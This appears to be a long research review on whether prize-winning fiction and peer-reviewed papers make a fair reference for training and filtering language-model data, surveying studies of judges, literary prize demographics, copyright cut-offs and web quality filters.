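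Training on expert text can be circular in the same way. Suppose a developer chooses texts that won prizes, chooses judges who trained in writing programmes, and declares the reward sound when the judges prefer the prize-winning texts. This may show only that prize juries and writing programmes share a taste. To avoid this, the judges must be able to reach verdicts the developer doesn't expect, so they need to read the texts without knowing where they came from and explain their preferences.

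### What trained and untrained readers reward

The experiment on imitating acclaimed authors appears in two papers, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* and the October 2025 paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Both report the same 28 expert writers, 50 authors, 240 pairs of excerpts and ethics approval number. They differ mainly in their panels of lay judges, which had 131 people in one paper and 516 in the other. Their matching results for experts therefore count as one finding.

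Five doctoral students in English helped choose the authors, about two-thirds of whom had won a major prize. Nearly all of the 28 writers came from American master's programmes in creative writing. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts by one author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage the author had written. The writer then wrote a new version of that passage for $75, with no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 30 models fine-tuned on living authors were not trained on the passage they had to recreate.

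The 28 writers later served as the expert judges but never judged their own work. In the version with 131 lay judges, three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair without knowing which excerpt a human had written, and the majority decided. They chose the excerpt they thought was better written and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to the original. The table shows how often each group preferred the machine-written excerpt.

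| Judges | Quality, prompted models | Style, prompted models | Quality, fine-tuned model | Style, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 28.0% | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges | 56.0% | 47.3% | 68.9% | 80.0% |

The paper's abstract says that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, which overstates the result for the prompted models. A 56% majority across 150 pairs could easily be chance, and on style the lay judges leaned slightly towards the humans. The larger panel clearly preferred the prompted models on writing quality, but not on style. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine passages to human ones, though the readers had chosen to take part.

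The two groups gave different reasons. Lay judges liked excerpts that flowed well, seemed organised and were easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although very long sentences are typical of his style.

Experts wrote an average of 126 words, compared with 79 for lay judges, and were more likely to quote particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the pacing, and marked down passages that told readers what they could work out for themselves. Two experts objected to the same overexplaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux.

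The experts still agreed more closely with one another after fine-tuning, and their agreement on writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may reflect shared schooling rather than a shared ability to recognise good writing. The experts all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and some raised the problem themselves in later interviews. One said that students reach these programmes having read the same books, and another compared the homogenising effect of AI to that of the programmes.

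Some of the experts also doubted their judgements after learning which excerpts were machine-written. One admitted reading mainly for readability and worried about choosing the easier excerpt over the more distinctive one. Experts may start to judge more like lay readers when the texts are short and they have ten pairs to get through.

The experts' reversal after fine-tuning gives premise 1 some support, because the training texts came from acclaimed authors. But the researchers did not fine-tune a model on books by competent but unacclaimed novelists, so any well-edited books might have produced the same improvement. The experts also never compared the model's output with Ernaux's or Wallace's own writing, only with imitations by less established writers, and people can write well without being good at imitating others.

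### When readers vote

Reader votes are the easiest credential to obtain and require no expertise. Fein and colleagues collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories from a shared prompt and vote on them. They paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as better.

Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later. The winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Reward models trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs picked the winner in new pairs 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

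The votes follow a pattern that a model can learn. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline, while many losers were dry or confusing. They acknowledge that votes also depend on social dynamics and an author's reputation.

The model's training on votes transferred poorly. On five benchmarks from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which rely heavily on experts' edits and judgements, its accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would score 50%. Those benchmarks consist largely of edited machine text, so the unfamiliar material may explain part of the drop. But the model's rankings of machine-written stories also matched lay readers' preferences only a little more often. When 46 crowd workers compared the story it ranked highest of 64 with the one it ranked lowest, they preferred the higher-ranked story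 only 56% of the time.

Untrained readers' judgments of poetry can differ widely from poets' literary reputations. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath, and used the results without picking the best. Readers, most of whom had little experience of poetry, correctly identified whether a person or the machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other readers rated the machine's poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but gave lower ratings when told a poem came from a machine.

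Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence. These readers preferred an early chatbot's imitations to Shakespeare, even though he has passed Hume's test of time as well as anyone. They may have lacked the practice that Hume thought a judge needs. It is also possible that a great poet's reputation rests on things that a first reading doesn't reveal, such as influence on later writers or how much a reader gains from rereading a poem.

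### One target or several

The experts in these studies disagree with each other about good writing, as well as with lay readers. Feld and colleagues recruited their writing experts partly through a plain-language consultancy, and asked them whether a paper was concise, easy to read and clear about its key messages. The editors' guideline recommended familiar words, a short distance between a noun and its verb, and less hedging. These are close to the qualities that the lay judges praised in fiction. An editor who followed the guideline would break up Wallace's sentences, though a creative-writing graduate would probably prefer them intact.

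Two experts could disagree about whether a text is well written without either being wrong. A reader wants an economics paper to be clear on the first pass and may want a novel to be strange. Hume conceded that some differences of taste come from temperament and age, with no fault on either side, and gave the example of a reader who may love Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty.

"Quality" therefore covers several targets, including readability and a distinctive voice. Referees look for soundness and importance, which have little to do with prose. Trained readers still agree well above chance when they judge the same kind of text for the same purpose, and both the economists and the writing experts noticed when editors repaired bad prose. Li and colleagues were right to learn separate rubrics for papers, fiction and encyclopedia articles, because a single score could hide a loss of voice behind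 a gain in readability.

How much of premise 1 holds depends on what the expert text is compared with. Peer review, prizes and editorial grades probably exclude a lot of bad writing, so a quality filter can use them to select published papers over random web pages. They are much weaker evidence when both texts are competent, as when RL-XAR compares a published introduction with one written by a leading model.

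## Whose writing the credentials select

Premise 2 is that the credentialed corpus is a fair sample of good writing. Whether this is true depends on which texts pass several stages of selection before a developer can use them. Somebody needs the time and training to write a text, a publisher has to accept it, and a jury or panel of referees has to approve it. Somebody then has to digitise it, and copying it has to be legal.

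Selection can depend on a writer's skill or on circumstance. If the same words would still be selected with a different name, date or address on them, the selection depends on the writing. Peters and Ceci came close to testing this when they resubmitted published psychology articles under invented names. Selection by copyright status clearly depends on circumstance, because a novel published in 1929 is free to copy in the United States and the same novel published in 1949 may not be.

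A writer's circumstances can also make them more skilled. Someone who can afford two years on a writing programme may leave it a better writer, and a jury that later picks their book may be judging purely on merit. That may be unfair to people who couldn't afford the programme, but it doesn't directly harm a corpus meant only to contain good prose. Premise 2 becomes doubtful when the corpus leaves out whole kinds of good writing.

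### How small advantages multiply

Suppose 2,000 people could each write an equally good novel. Half are in group A, who have a mild advantage such as a well-connected teacher, and half are in group B. At each of five stages, 60% of group A and 50% of group B get through.

| Stage | Group A left | Group B left | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Finds time to write the novel | 600 | 500 | 55% |
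| Finds a publisher | 360 | 250 | 59% |
| Wins a prize | 216 | 125 | 63% |
| Someone digitises the book | 130 | 63 | 67% |
| The law allows copying | 78 | 31 | 71% |

No single stage looks very unfair, but group A ends up with 71% of the corpus. The final ratio of A to B is the starting ratio multiplied by the ratio of their pass rates at each stage, which here gives 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If the ratio of pass rates were 1.5 at each stage, the final ratio would be 7.6 and group A would have 88% of the corpus. Real pass rates are far lower than these, but only their ratio affects the result.

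In *The Iowa Pipeline*, the literary scholar Dan Sinykin followed the 3,006 people who graduated from the Iowa Writers' Workshop, the best-known American writing programme, between 1931 and 2014. Of these, 300 won a grant from the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, and 125 won a major prize. Graduates with a grant were 14 times as likely to win a prize as those without one, which works out at roughly one in four compared with one in fifty. Graduates who had stayed at MacDowell, a residency for artists, were 7.8 times as likely to win as those who hadn't. Sinykin used an AI coding tool to match names across the datasets and warns that there are probably some minor mistakes.

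Graduates with both the grant and the residency were 44 times as likely to win a prize as those with neither. If the two advantages were independent, they would multiply to about 109 times, so the grant and the residency partly select the same people. The figures don't show why these graduates were more likely to win. A grant gives writers time to write and impresses the next committee, but the grant panel and the prize jury may also have recognised the same talent.

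### Who wins American literary prizes

Much of the evidence on prize-winners comes from *The Index of Major Literary Prizes in the US*, which the literary scholars Grossman, Spahr and Young compiled largely by hand. It lists the winners of 52 prose and poetry prizes worth at least $10,000, from 1918 to 2020, and the judges of 39 of them. The scholars took each writer's education from biographies and interviews. They counted anyone who mentioned attending a university as having attended, with or without a degree, and left the entry blank if they found nothing.

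*Literary Prizes Under Scrutiny* (DeGregorio, 2023) reports that about 40% of the prize winners went to an Ivy League college, a share that held steady for a century. Half of the winners with a master's degree in creative writing attended one of four universities: Columbia, New York University, the University of California at Irvine, or Iowa. *Fuck the Poetry Police* (Sinykin, 2023) reports that imprints of Penguin Random House published about a quarter of recent winning titles and that four other presses published about half.

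Sinykin also repeats the trio's most striking figure, that writers with an elite degree are nine times more likely to win than those without one. The comparison group was a random sample of writers in Books in Print, as the extract in MetaFilter's *If you want a literary award, simply attend Harvard* (2023) shows, and that database includes self-published books. Many people in such a sample never tried to write the kind of book that wins a literary prize, and some write badly. So unlike the table above, the ninefold figure doesn't compare equally good writers. Grossman and colleagues deny that the pattern simply reflects excellence, and point to gifted students they have taught at less famous programmes. They are experienced teachers, but they haven't measured how many such students there are.

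Spahr and Young's evidence on judges is strongest for poetry. In *On Poets and Prizes*, they studied 429 winning poets and found that 41% had also judged prizes, most of them about six times. Nine poets with ties to all five of the leading awards together won 78 prizes. These nine also helped award almost half of all the poetry prizes given from 1948 to 2015, including 24 to one another. Poetry is a small field where people admire their friends' work, and Spahr and Young don't accuse anyone of fraud. Both are poets and admit to similar entanglements.

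Fiction is more open than poetry by at least one measure, since only 15% of its winners have won more than once, compared with about a third of the poets. But its juries also rely on a few people. In WNYC Studios' *Who Cares About Literary Prizes?*, the literary scholar Alexander Manshel says that five people made up more than 20% of Pulitzer jurors over 35 years, and that most of the frequent jurors were professional reviewers. A juror's taste, unlike random error, doesn't average out if the same juror keeps coming back.

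The styles that prizes leave out bear most directly on premise 2. Spahr and Young found that experimental poets, from the Beats onwards, win only occasionally, and that juries traditionally passed over poets who write for live performance. A reference corpus of prize-winning poems would therefore contain plenty of good poetry but hardly any experimental or performance poetry.

A later stage of selection can also offset an earlier one, as recent prize juries have done with some of the racial imbalance in publishing. DeGregorio reports that white writers produced about 90% of the titles in circulation in this century, yet writers of colour won about a third of the major prizes from 2000 to 2018. Per title, they won at over four times the rate of white writers. But the winners of colour had a narrower range of educational backgrounds than the white winners. In this century, 55% of them held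 a master's degree in creative writing, compared with 34% of white winners.

### What prize-winning prose is like

Even a narrow group of winners could write in many different ways, so a developer also needs to know whether their prose is distinctive. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) tested this on 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They labelled 618 as canonical because they appeared in anthologies, college courses or a classics series. Nobel laureates wrote 85 of the novels, 144 had been longlisted for the Pulitzer Prize or the National Book Award, and 228 were bestsellers. Some novels had more than one label, and nearly 8,000 had none.

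For each novel, a program measured the variety of the vocabulary, the difficulty of the sentences, and the rise and fall of positive and negative emotion. It also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model (here GPT-2) predicts the next word poorly. A classifier used these measurements to separate the labelled novels from the unlabelled ones. Its best F1 score was 77%, where 100% is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged novels that belonged to the category with the share of novels in the category that the classifier flagged.

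That is a moderately good result on a difficult test, since the unlabelled group included Tolkien, Agatha Christie and Stephen King. The labelled categories were harder to tell apart from one another, which suggests that novels with different kinds of prestige share some features. But the Nobel group contained only 18 authors, so a classifier might partly have learned to recognise individual writers.

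Canonical novels had the highest perplexity, followed by those listed for awards. Bizzoni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which award-winning novels were harder to read, while users of the book site Goodreads rated easier ones higher. In *Good Reads and Easy Novels*, Bizzoni, Moreira and colleagues likewise found that more readable novels are generally more popular on open platforms. A developer who chose novels by Goodreads rating would therefore collect plainer prose than one who chose them by prize. In *Measuring Literary Quality*, Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024) criticize most quantitative studies for treating a single measure of quality as the gold standard without fully considering what it represents.

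Some features of admired prose may be less tied to one institution. In *Features of Timelessness*, Van Zundert (2020) found that sentence length varied more in fiction that stayed popular for decades than in former bestsellers. Sentence length also varied more in the passages by prize-winning authors that Li and colleagues used than in the untrained model's continuations, with standard deviations of 12.6 and 6.4 words respectively.

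It is less clear whether writing programmes have changed the prose style of novels. Post45's *Mobilizing Literature* credits Mark McGurl's book *The Program Era* (2009) with showing how essential these programmes were to American literature after the Second World War. But a programme can shape writers' careers and subjects without much changing how they write sentences. Programmes also choose their students, so if their graduates do write alike, selection may explain it as much as teaching does.

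### What a published paper has to look like

Research papers go through different selections, starting with language. S2ORC, the collection Li and colleagues drew on, consists of papers in English. A researcher who grew up speaking Japanese or Portuguese has to write in a second language or pay for help. The editing experiment by Feld and colleagues suggests how large this disadvantage is. Most of the students in it were not native English speakers, and professional editing raised the economists' estimate of the students' papers' chance of acceptance by a factor of 1.14, close to the mild advantage at each stage of the table.

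Selection by referees depends on the writing itself, so it counts as selection for skill. But the skill is command of the English that referees expect, and a referee may mistake correct Indian or Nigerian English for an error.

Elite universities also dominate humanities publishing, even more than they dominate hiring, according to a study of four leading journals by Andrew Piper and Chad Wellmon, reported in Inside Higher Ed. These universities have larger graduate programmes, but that could explain only a small part of the effect. Piper and Wellmon found a correlation of 0.367 between a programme's size and the number of articles published. Squaring the correlation shows that size explains about 13% of the variation, not the little over a third they suggested. The rest need not be favouritism, because elite universities may also recruit the strongest researchers.

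Li and colleagues' method also requires each paper to have an abstract, an introduction, a related-work section and a conclusion. This format suits experimental computer science, but it would exclude many mathematics papers, which discuss earlier work in the introduction and often stop after the last proof. It would also exclude nearly every essay in history or philosophy.

The learned rubrics narrow the format further by limiting related-work sections to other people's research. Many good related-work sections also explain how the new paper differs from earlier work.

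Journals have long preferred positive results, so a corpus of published papers also contains few good accounts of ideas that didn't work. When Li and colleagues needed documented failures for an unrelated experiment on dead-end research ideas, they got them from clinical trial registries, a catalogue of medical practices that later trials overturned, and a project that repeated psychology experiments.

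Referees also ask whether a paper is original and significant, so authors have a reason to call their work novel and important in the opening paragraph. The model that chose Li and colleagues' 13 best-written papers rated papers on "positioning", "motivation" and "results communication" as well as clarity and concision. An author can do well on all of these without exaggerating, but a plain report of an inconclusive experiment would probably score lower than an equally well-written announcement of a breakthrough.

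Free access changes the mix of subjects. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists routinely post free copies of their papers, and many medical funders require free access. Historians and literary scholars publish more of their work in books and subscription journals. A corpus of free papers will therefore contain a lot of medicine and computer science and relatively little history, regardless of the quality of the writing. A free copy may also be a draft posted before peer review.

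### What copyright leaves

American copyright in older books lasts until the end of the 95th calendar year after publication, so in 2026 any book published in the United States before 1931 is free to copy. Books from 1931 to 1963 are also free if nobody renewed their copyright, but prize-winning novels kept earning money, so their owners had good reason to renew.

For the Pulitzer Prize, the 1931 cut-off leaves 13 winning novels by 12 authors. They run from Ernest Poole's *His Family*, which won in 1918, to Margaret Ayer Barnes's *Years of Grace*, published in 1930 and awarded the prize in 1931. Pearl Buck's *The Good Earth* will join them in January 2027. Six of the 12 authors were women, but the best-known portrait of Black life in the American South among these novels, *Scarlet Sister Mary*, is by Julia Peterkin, the white wife of a plantation owner.

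The cut-off removes the whole period in which the winners became more diverse. PEN America's *Reading Between the Lines* cites an estimate that white authors wrote 95% of American fiction books published between 1950 and 2018. Almost all of those books, and almost all of the remaining 5%, are under copyright, so a developer who relies on Project Gutenberg gets very little from either group. The cut-off also removes the influence of the writing programmes, because the Iowa workshop only opened in the 1930s. The findings about elite programmes therefore matter for a corpus of recent prize-winners, such as the one Chakrabarty and colleagues used, but hardly apply to Li and colleagues' fiction.

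The Nobel Prize covers more countries, but copyright limits it in the same way. William Faulkner, who won the 1949 prize, qualifies through early novels such as *The Sound and the Fury* (1929), while Toni Morrison, who published her first novel in 1970, doesn't qualify. For laureates who wrote in other languages, the free English text is usually an old translation. The English in a Project Gutenberg copy of a novel by Knut Hamsun or Selma Lagerlöf was written by a translator, who didn't win the prize.

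Digitisation narrows the selection further. Volunteers produce Project Gutenberg's books and largely choose which ones to work on, so a forgotten novel can become training data this way only if a volunteer takes an interest in it.

### Removing what the model remembers

The last selection step in RL-XAR removes passages the model appears to have memorized. Li and colleagues ask a model to continue a passage and drop the example if the continuation reproduces 20 consecutive words of the original, or more than 5% of the original's 13-word sequences. They also prefer less widely read novels and Wikipedia articles that few people visit.

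Filtering out memorised text makes sense because a model that knows a page by heart can score well on it without having learned to write. But models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and people copy, quote and teach the books they admire most, so the filter tends to remove the books that Hume's test of time would favour. Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, which won the Pulitzer in 1921, is less likely to be chosen under these rules than one of her novels that few people now read.

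The filter weakens the link between the credential and the text, though the corpus may still be good, since a minor novel by Wharton is probably better than most novels. A larger model has usually memorized more, so its developer would have to look for still more obscure books.

### How much the narrowness matters

A developer who avoids prizes and journals still has to select writing somehow. Human raters bring their own backgrounds and tastes, and they are usually anonymous. A public credential is easier to examine. Grossman and colleagues could count universities and judges because prizes publish the names of their winners and, usually, their juries. Outsiders could not do the same for a company's raters without the company's help.

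Some of the narrowness is also intentional. A corpus that represented all writing in proportion would contain mostly hurried and mediocre prose. A model used to draft computer-science papers has little need for performance poetry, so a corpus without it may still be a fair sample for that use. Premise 2 is fairly safe when the credential, the corpus and the intended use all belong to the same field.

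The case for selecting text by its authors' credentials is much weaker when a developer presents a narrow corpus as a standard for writing in general. A model can learn something about good prose from both old novels by prize-winning authors and recent computer-science papers, but even together they contain no contemporary fiction, no essays, and very little English from outside Britain and the United States. A developer can fill some of these gaps by licensing recent books or using prizes from other countries. Giving more weight to neglected styles that are already in the corpus also helps, but it can't add novels that no publisher accepted.

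## What reference corpora do when they filter training data

Quality filters provide the longest-running test of premise 2. A filter compares millions of web pages with one reference corpus, and researchers can check which ones it drops. Well-written pages on any subject should score well if the corpus is a fair sample, but if it is narrow, good pages will score badly when their subject or style is missing from it.

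### How the GPT-3 filter worked

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contained nearly a trillion words, but OpenAI found it lower in quality than curated collections. The company therefore trained a classifier to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from a reference corpus of books, Wikipedia and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

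A classifier of this kind gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if the phrase is more common in the reference corpus and negative if it is more common in the random pages. It adds up the weights on a new page and converts the total into a score s between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference corpus. The score doesn't measure whether the page makes sense, and shuffling the page's paragraphs would barely change it.

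OpenAI did not use a fixed pass mark. For each page, the program draws a random number and keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 − s. The chance of keeping a page works out at

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^α,

where a higher α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset that copied the method, set α to 3. A page with a score of 0 then had a 12.5% chance of getting in, a page with 0.5 had a 30% chance, and a page with 1 always got in. Overall, the filter kept 24% of the pages. The reference corpus for this filter consisted entirely of pages popular on Reddit, so the credential was a handful of reader votes.

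OpenAI filtered far more strictly, cutting 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. It also trained GPT-3 directly on the curated collections, which supplied about 40% of the training text. Training repeated Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of the filtered web pages. The reference corpus therefore influenced the model both as training text and as the standard for selecting the rest.

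### Whose school newspaper scores well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and popular web links, and 240 million words of random web text. Their version told the two apart 91.7% of the time.

They then scored 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School papers suit this test because students all over the country write the same kinds of article, and census data describe the area around each school.

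Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest when the others were held constant. The average score rose by one percentage point if home values doubled, if the school had about four times as many students, if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher, or if the urban share of the county's population was 14 points higher.

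The effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in an entirely rural county where 20% do. If the first school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, Gururangan and colleagues' model predicts a gap of about 12 points. But the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also left out schools that didn't use a particular website template, probably including the poorest and the richest.

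These differences don't prove the filter was unfair, because students at richer schools may write better. Gururangan and colleagues had no readers rate the articles, so they can't tell whether the filter favored wealthy areas or favored good prose, which may be more common there.

The filter's scores for 10,000 student opinion pieces varied with topic. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher, so even a well-written article about food started at a disadvantage. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took off 5.

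### Comparing the filter with other judges

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three other kinds of judgement. For news, they found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from outlets that a media-rating site classed as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it classed as unreliable. With this many articles, they would probably have detected even a small difference. The result is more relevant to the facts a model might absorb than to prose, because an unreliable outlet can employ competent writers.

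The comparison with essay grades comes closer to testing writing. The researchers scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was 0.12, so grades explained about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The essay question made a much larger difference. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, while the difference between high and low grades was about 8 points. The travel question tends to draw out personal stories, which are rare in newspapers and encyclopedias.

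In the last comparison, which used Pulitzer Prize-winning books, nonfiction and novels scored fairly well, but poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. This is most likely because the reference books included many novels and little poetry or drama, so an amateur novel resembled them more than a prize-winning poem did.

Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter's preferences as a language ideology. Linguists use this term for beliefs, often unspoken, that people use to justify treating some ways of speaking and writing as better than others. They argue that every corpus reflects a language ideology, even one chosen by exam boards or prize juries, so no corpus is truly general-purpose. Developers still have to remove duplicated boilerplate, stray code and pornography from web text, so the researchers ask them to state what the model is for, which texts they excluded, and why.

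### Changing only the reference corpus

The school newspaper study tested one mixed reference corpus. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) varied the corpus and kept the rest of the classifier the same. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used these pages to work out what the owners did and where they were based, and then scored another page from each site.

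The table shows the occupations that gained and lost most under each reference corpus. One column gives the share of an occupation's pages that scored in the top 10%, and the other gives the share that scored in the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be about 10%.

| Reference corpus | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, popular Reddit links and books | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
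| Popular Reddit links | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

Some of this could reflect writing skill, since foreign correspondents write for a living and home inspectors don't. But every row covers the same pages, and when Lucy and colleagues changed the reference corpus from Reddit links to Wikipedia, sopranos replaced game developers near the top. They conclude that these filters may select for subject matter. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher.

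Region mattered less than subject for these classifiers. The clearest regional differences came from other filters that developers use alongside them. One English-language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the East Asian pages mixed languages, but language detectors also misclassify English text with many foreign names. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

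Filters that use the same reference corpus can produce different results if they measure similarity to it differently. Lucy and colleagues compared the Wikipedia classifier with an older method from Wenzek and colleagues' *CCNet* (2019), which scores pages by how predictable they are. The two methods' average scores for 50 subjects had a correlation of only 0.38.

### Whether filtering makes a better model

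A narrow filter might still be worthwhile if it produced a better model. Gao (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, using a copy of GPT-3's filtering method with pages linked from popular Reddit posts as the reference corpus. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of the pages, and trained a model on 40 gigabytes of text from each level. Keeping the amount of text equal meant that a strict filter could not do worse just because it left less training data.

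As the filter became stricter, average accuracy across 13 tests rose and then fell. Gao suspected that heavy filtering kept pages that superficially resembled the reference corpus rather than good pages. To check, he measured how much of the surviving text resembled books. If the filter selected for quality in general, that share should have grown as junk disappeared. Instead, it held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages and then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier.

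This is consistent with premise 2 being false, although several of the tests showed no clear trend and Gao tried only one classifier. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) later found that quality filtering also made a model worse at recognising toxic text and more likely to produce it.

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) selected training data using GPT-3.5's judgments instead of a reference corpus. GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities, including educational value and how polished and beautiful the style was. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict these choices and used it to rate a collection of 260 billion tokens. They then trained new models on 30 billion tokens selected for each quality.

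Selecting for educational value produced the best model, which beat a model trained on randomly chosen text by an average of 1.8% over ten tests, about as much as training for 50% longer would have. Selecting for writing style produced the model that best predicted unseen text but hardly improved test results.

That result suggests that good prose, at least as GPT-3.5 judged it, isn't necessarily useful training data. GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers on style over 97% of the time, but only for pairs chosen because the difference was obvious. The ten tests covered reading comprehension, common sense and factual knowledge, so a model's prose could improve a great deal without changing its scores.

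### What recent datasets use as a reference

Developers have since moved away from encyclopedias and books as the standard. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of filter and got the best results from a simple word-based classifier. The classifier's reference corpus included OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers. The project's widely used dataset also drew on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

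FineWeb-Edu, another popular dataset from 2024, relies on an LLM judge. Its developers had a Llama 3 model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026). They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings, because running the large one on the whole web would have cost too much. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses similar classifiers.

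*MiniCPM4* (2025) combines these approaches. Its positive examples include pages that an LLM judge rated above 4, instruction data, real teaching materials, and textbook-style passages written by a language model. Most of the reference text in these datasets has not passed peer review or won a prize. Developers got good results with explanations by anonymous Reddit users and by other models, so these datasets give little direct support to the idea that expert text makes the best standard.

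Rewording web text in Wikipedia's style still tends to raise its quality scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model reword 100,000 web documents in the style of a Wikipedia article while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. At the usual pass mark of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of documents failed in their original form but passed after rewording. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

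Some of the increase in scores after rewording could be justified, since a clearer layout may make a page more educational. The rewording model may also have added or changed information. But the LLM judge behind the classifier also seems to score documents too highly. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the judge did. The raters were master's students, and the researchers picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewording, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

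### Higher test scores without better writing

If a filter doesn't reliably find good writing, its benefits must come from something else. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) investigated what that is. They filtered the same web collection with several reference corpora, trained small models on the results, and tested them mainly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

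Stricter filtering generally raised the test score, but one filter, based on mathematical web pages, did worse when it became very strict, probably because it kept only specialised text. The fall in scores that Gao found therefore depends on the reference corpus as well as on how much text a developer removes.

The researchers then checked how well each model predicted the reference corpus. If filtering worked by making the training data more like the reference text, these predictions should have improved along with the test score. For most reference corpora, they improved at first and then got worse. For two of them, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

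Nait Saada and colleagues explain that the classifier scores pages on how much they differ from most of the web, as well as on how closely they resemble the reference corpus. In effect, it uses only the part of the corpus that is least like ordinary web text. When they split one reference corpus into ten groups by score, they found that stricter filtering made models better at predicting text in the top group but worse at predicting text in the bottom group. The top group was also the closest in content to the science questions.

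A filter can raise test scores by removing junk or by changing the mix of subjects. Suppose a web collection contains spam, well-written pages about gardening, and clumsy but accurate pages about physics. A model trained only on the physics pages will answer more science questions correctly, even though the gardening pages are better written. Of the reference corpora Nait Saada and colleagues tried, ARC-Easy's own questions produced the best test scores, though they aren't examples of good writing.

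In another experiment, they tested whether a reference corpus should be used as training data if it is large enough. They filtered the web collection and kept the top 20% as a new reference corpus, which was large enough to train on. A model trained directly on it scored 50.1%. When they instead used it as the reference for a second round of filtering and trained on the top 1%, the score rose to 53.8%. The result shows that a collection can be more useful for choosing training data than as training data. It doesn't show that web pages make better training data than prize-winning novels, because this reference corpus was itself filtered web text.

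### Training on everything

The case for filtering also depends on the developer's computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. They judged each model by how well it predicted three other text collections, including FineWeb-Edu.

Small models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text, given long enough training. Large models even benefited from additional web documents whose words had been shuffled, possibly because a large model can learn from bad text without it interfering with what the model learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep the two separate.

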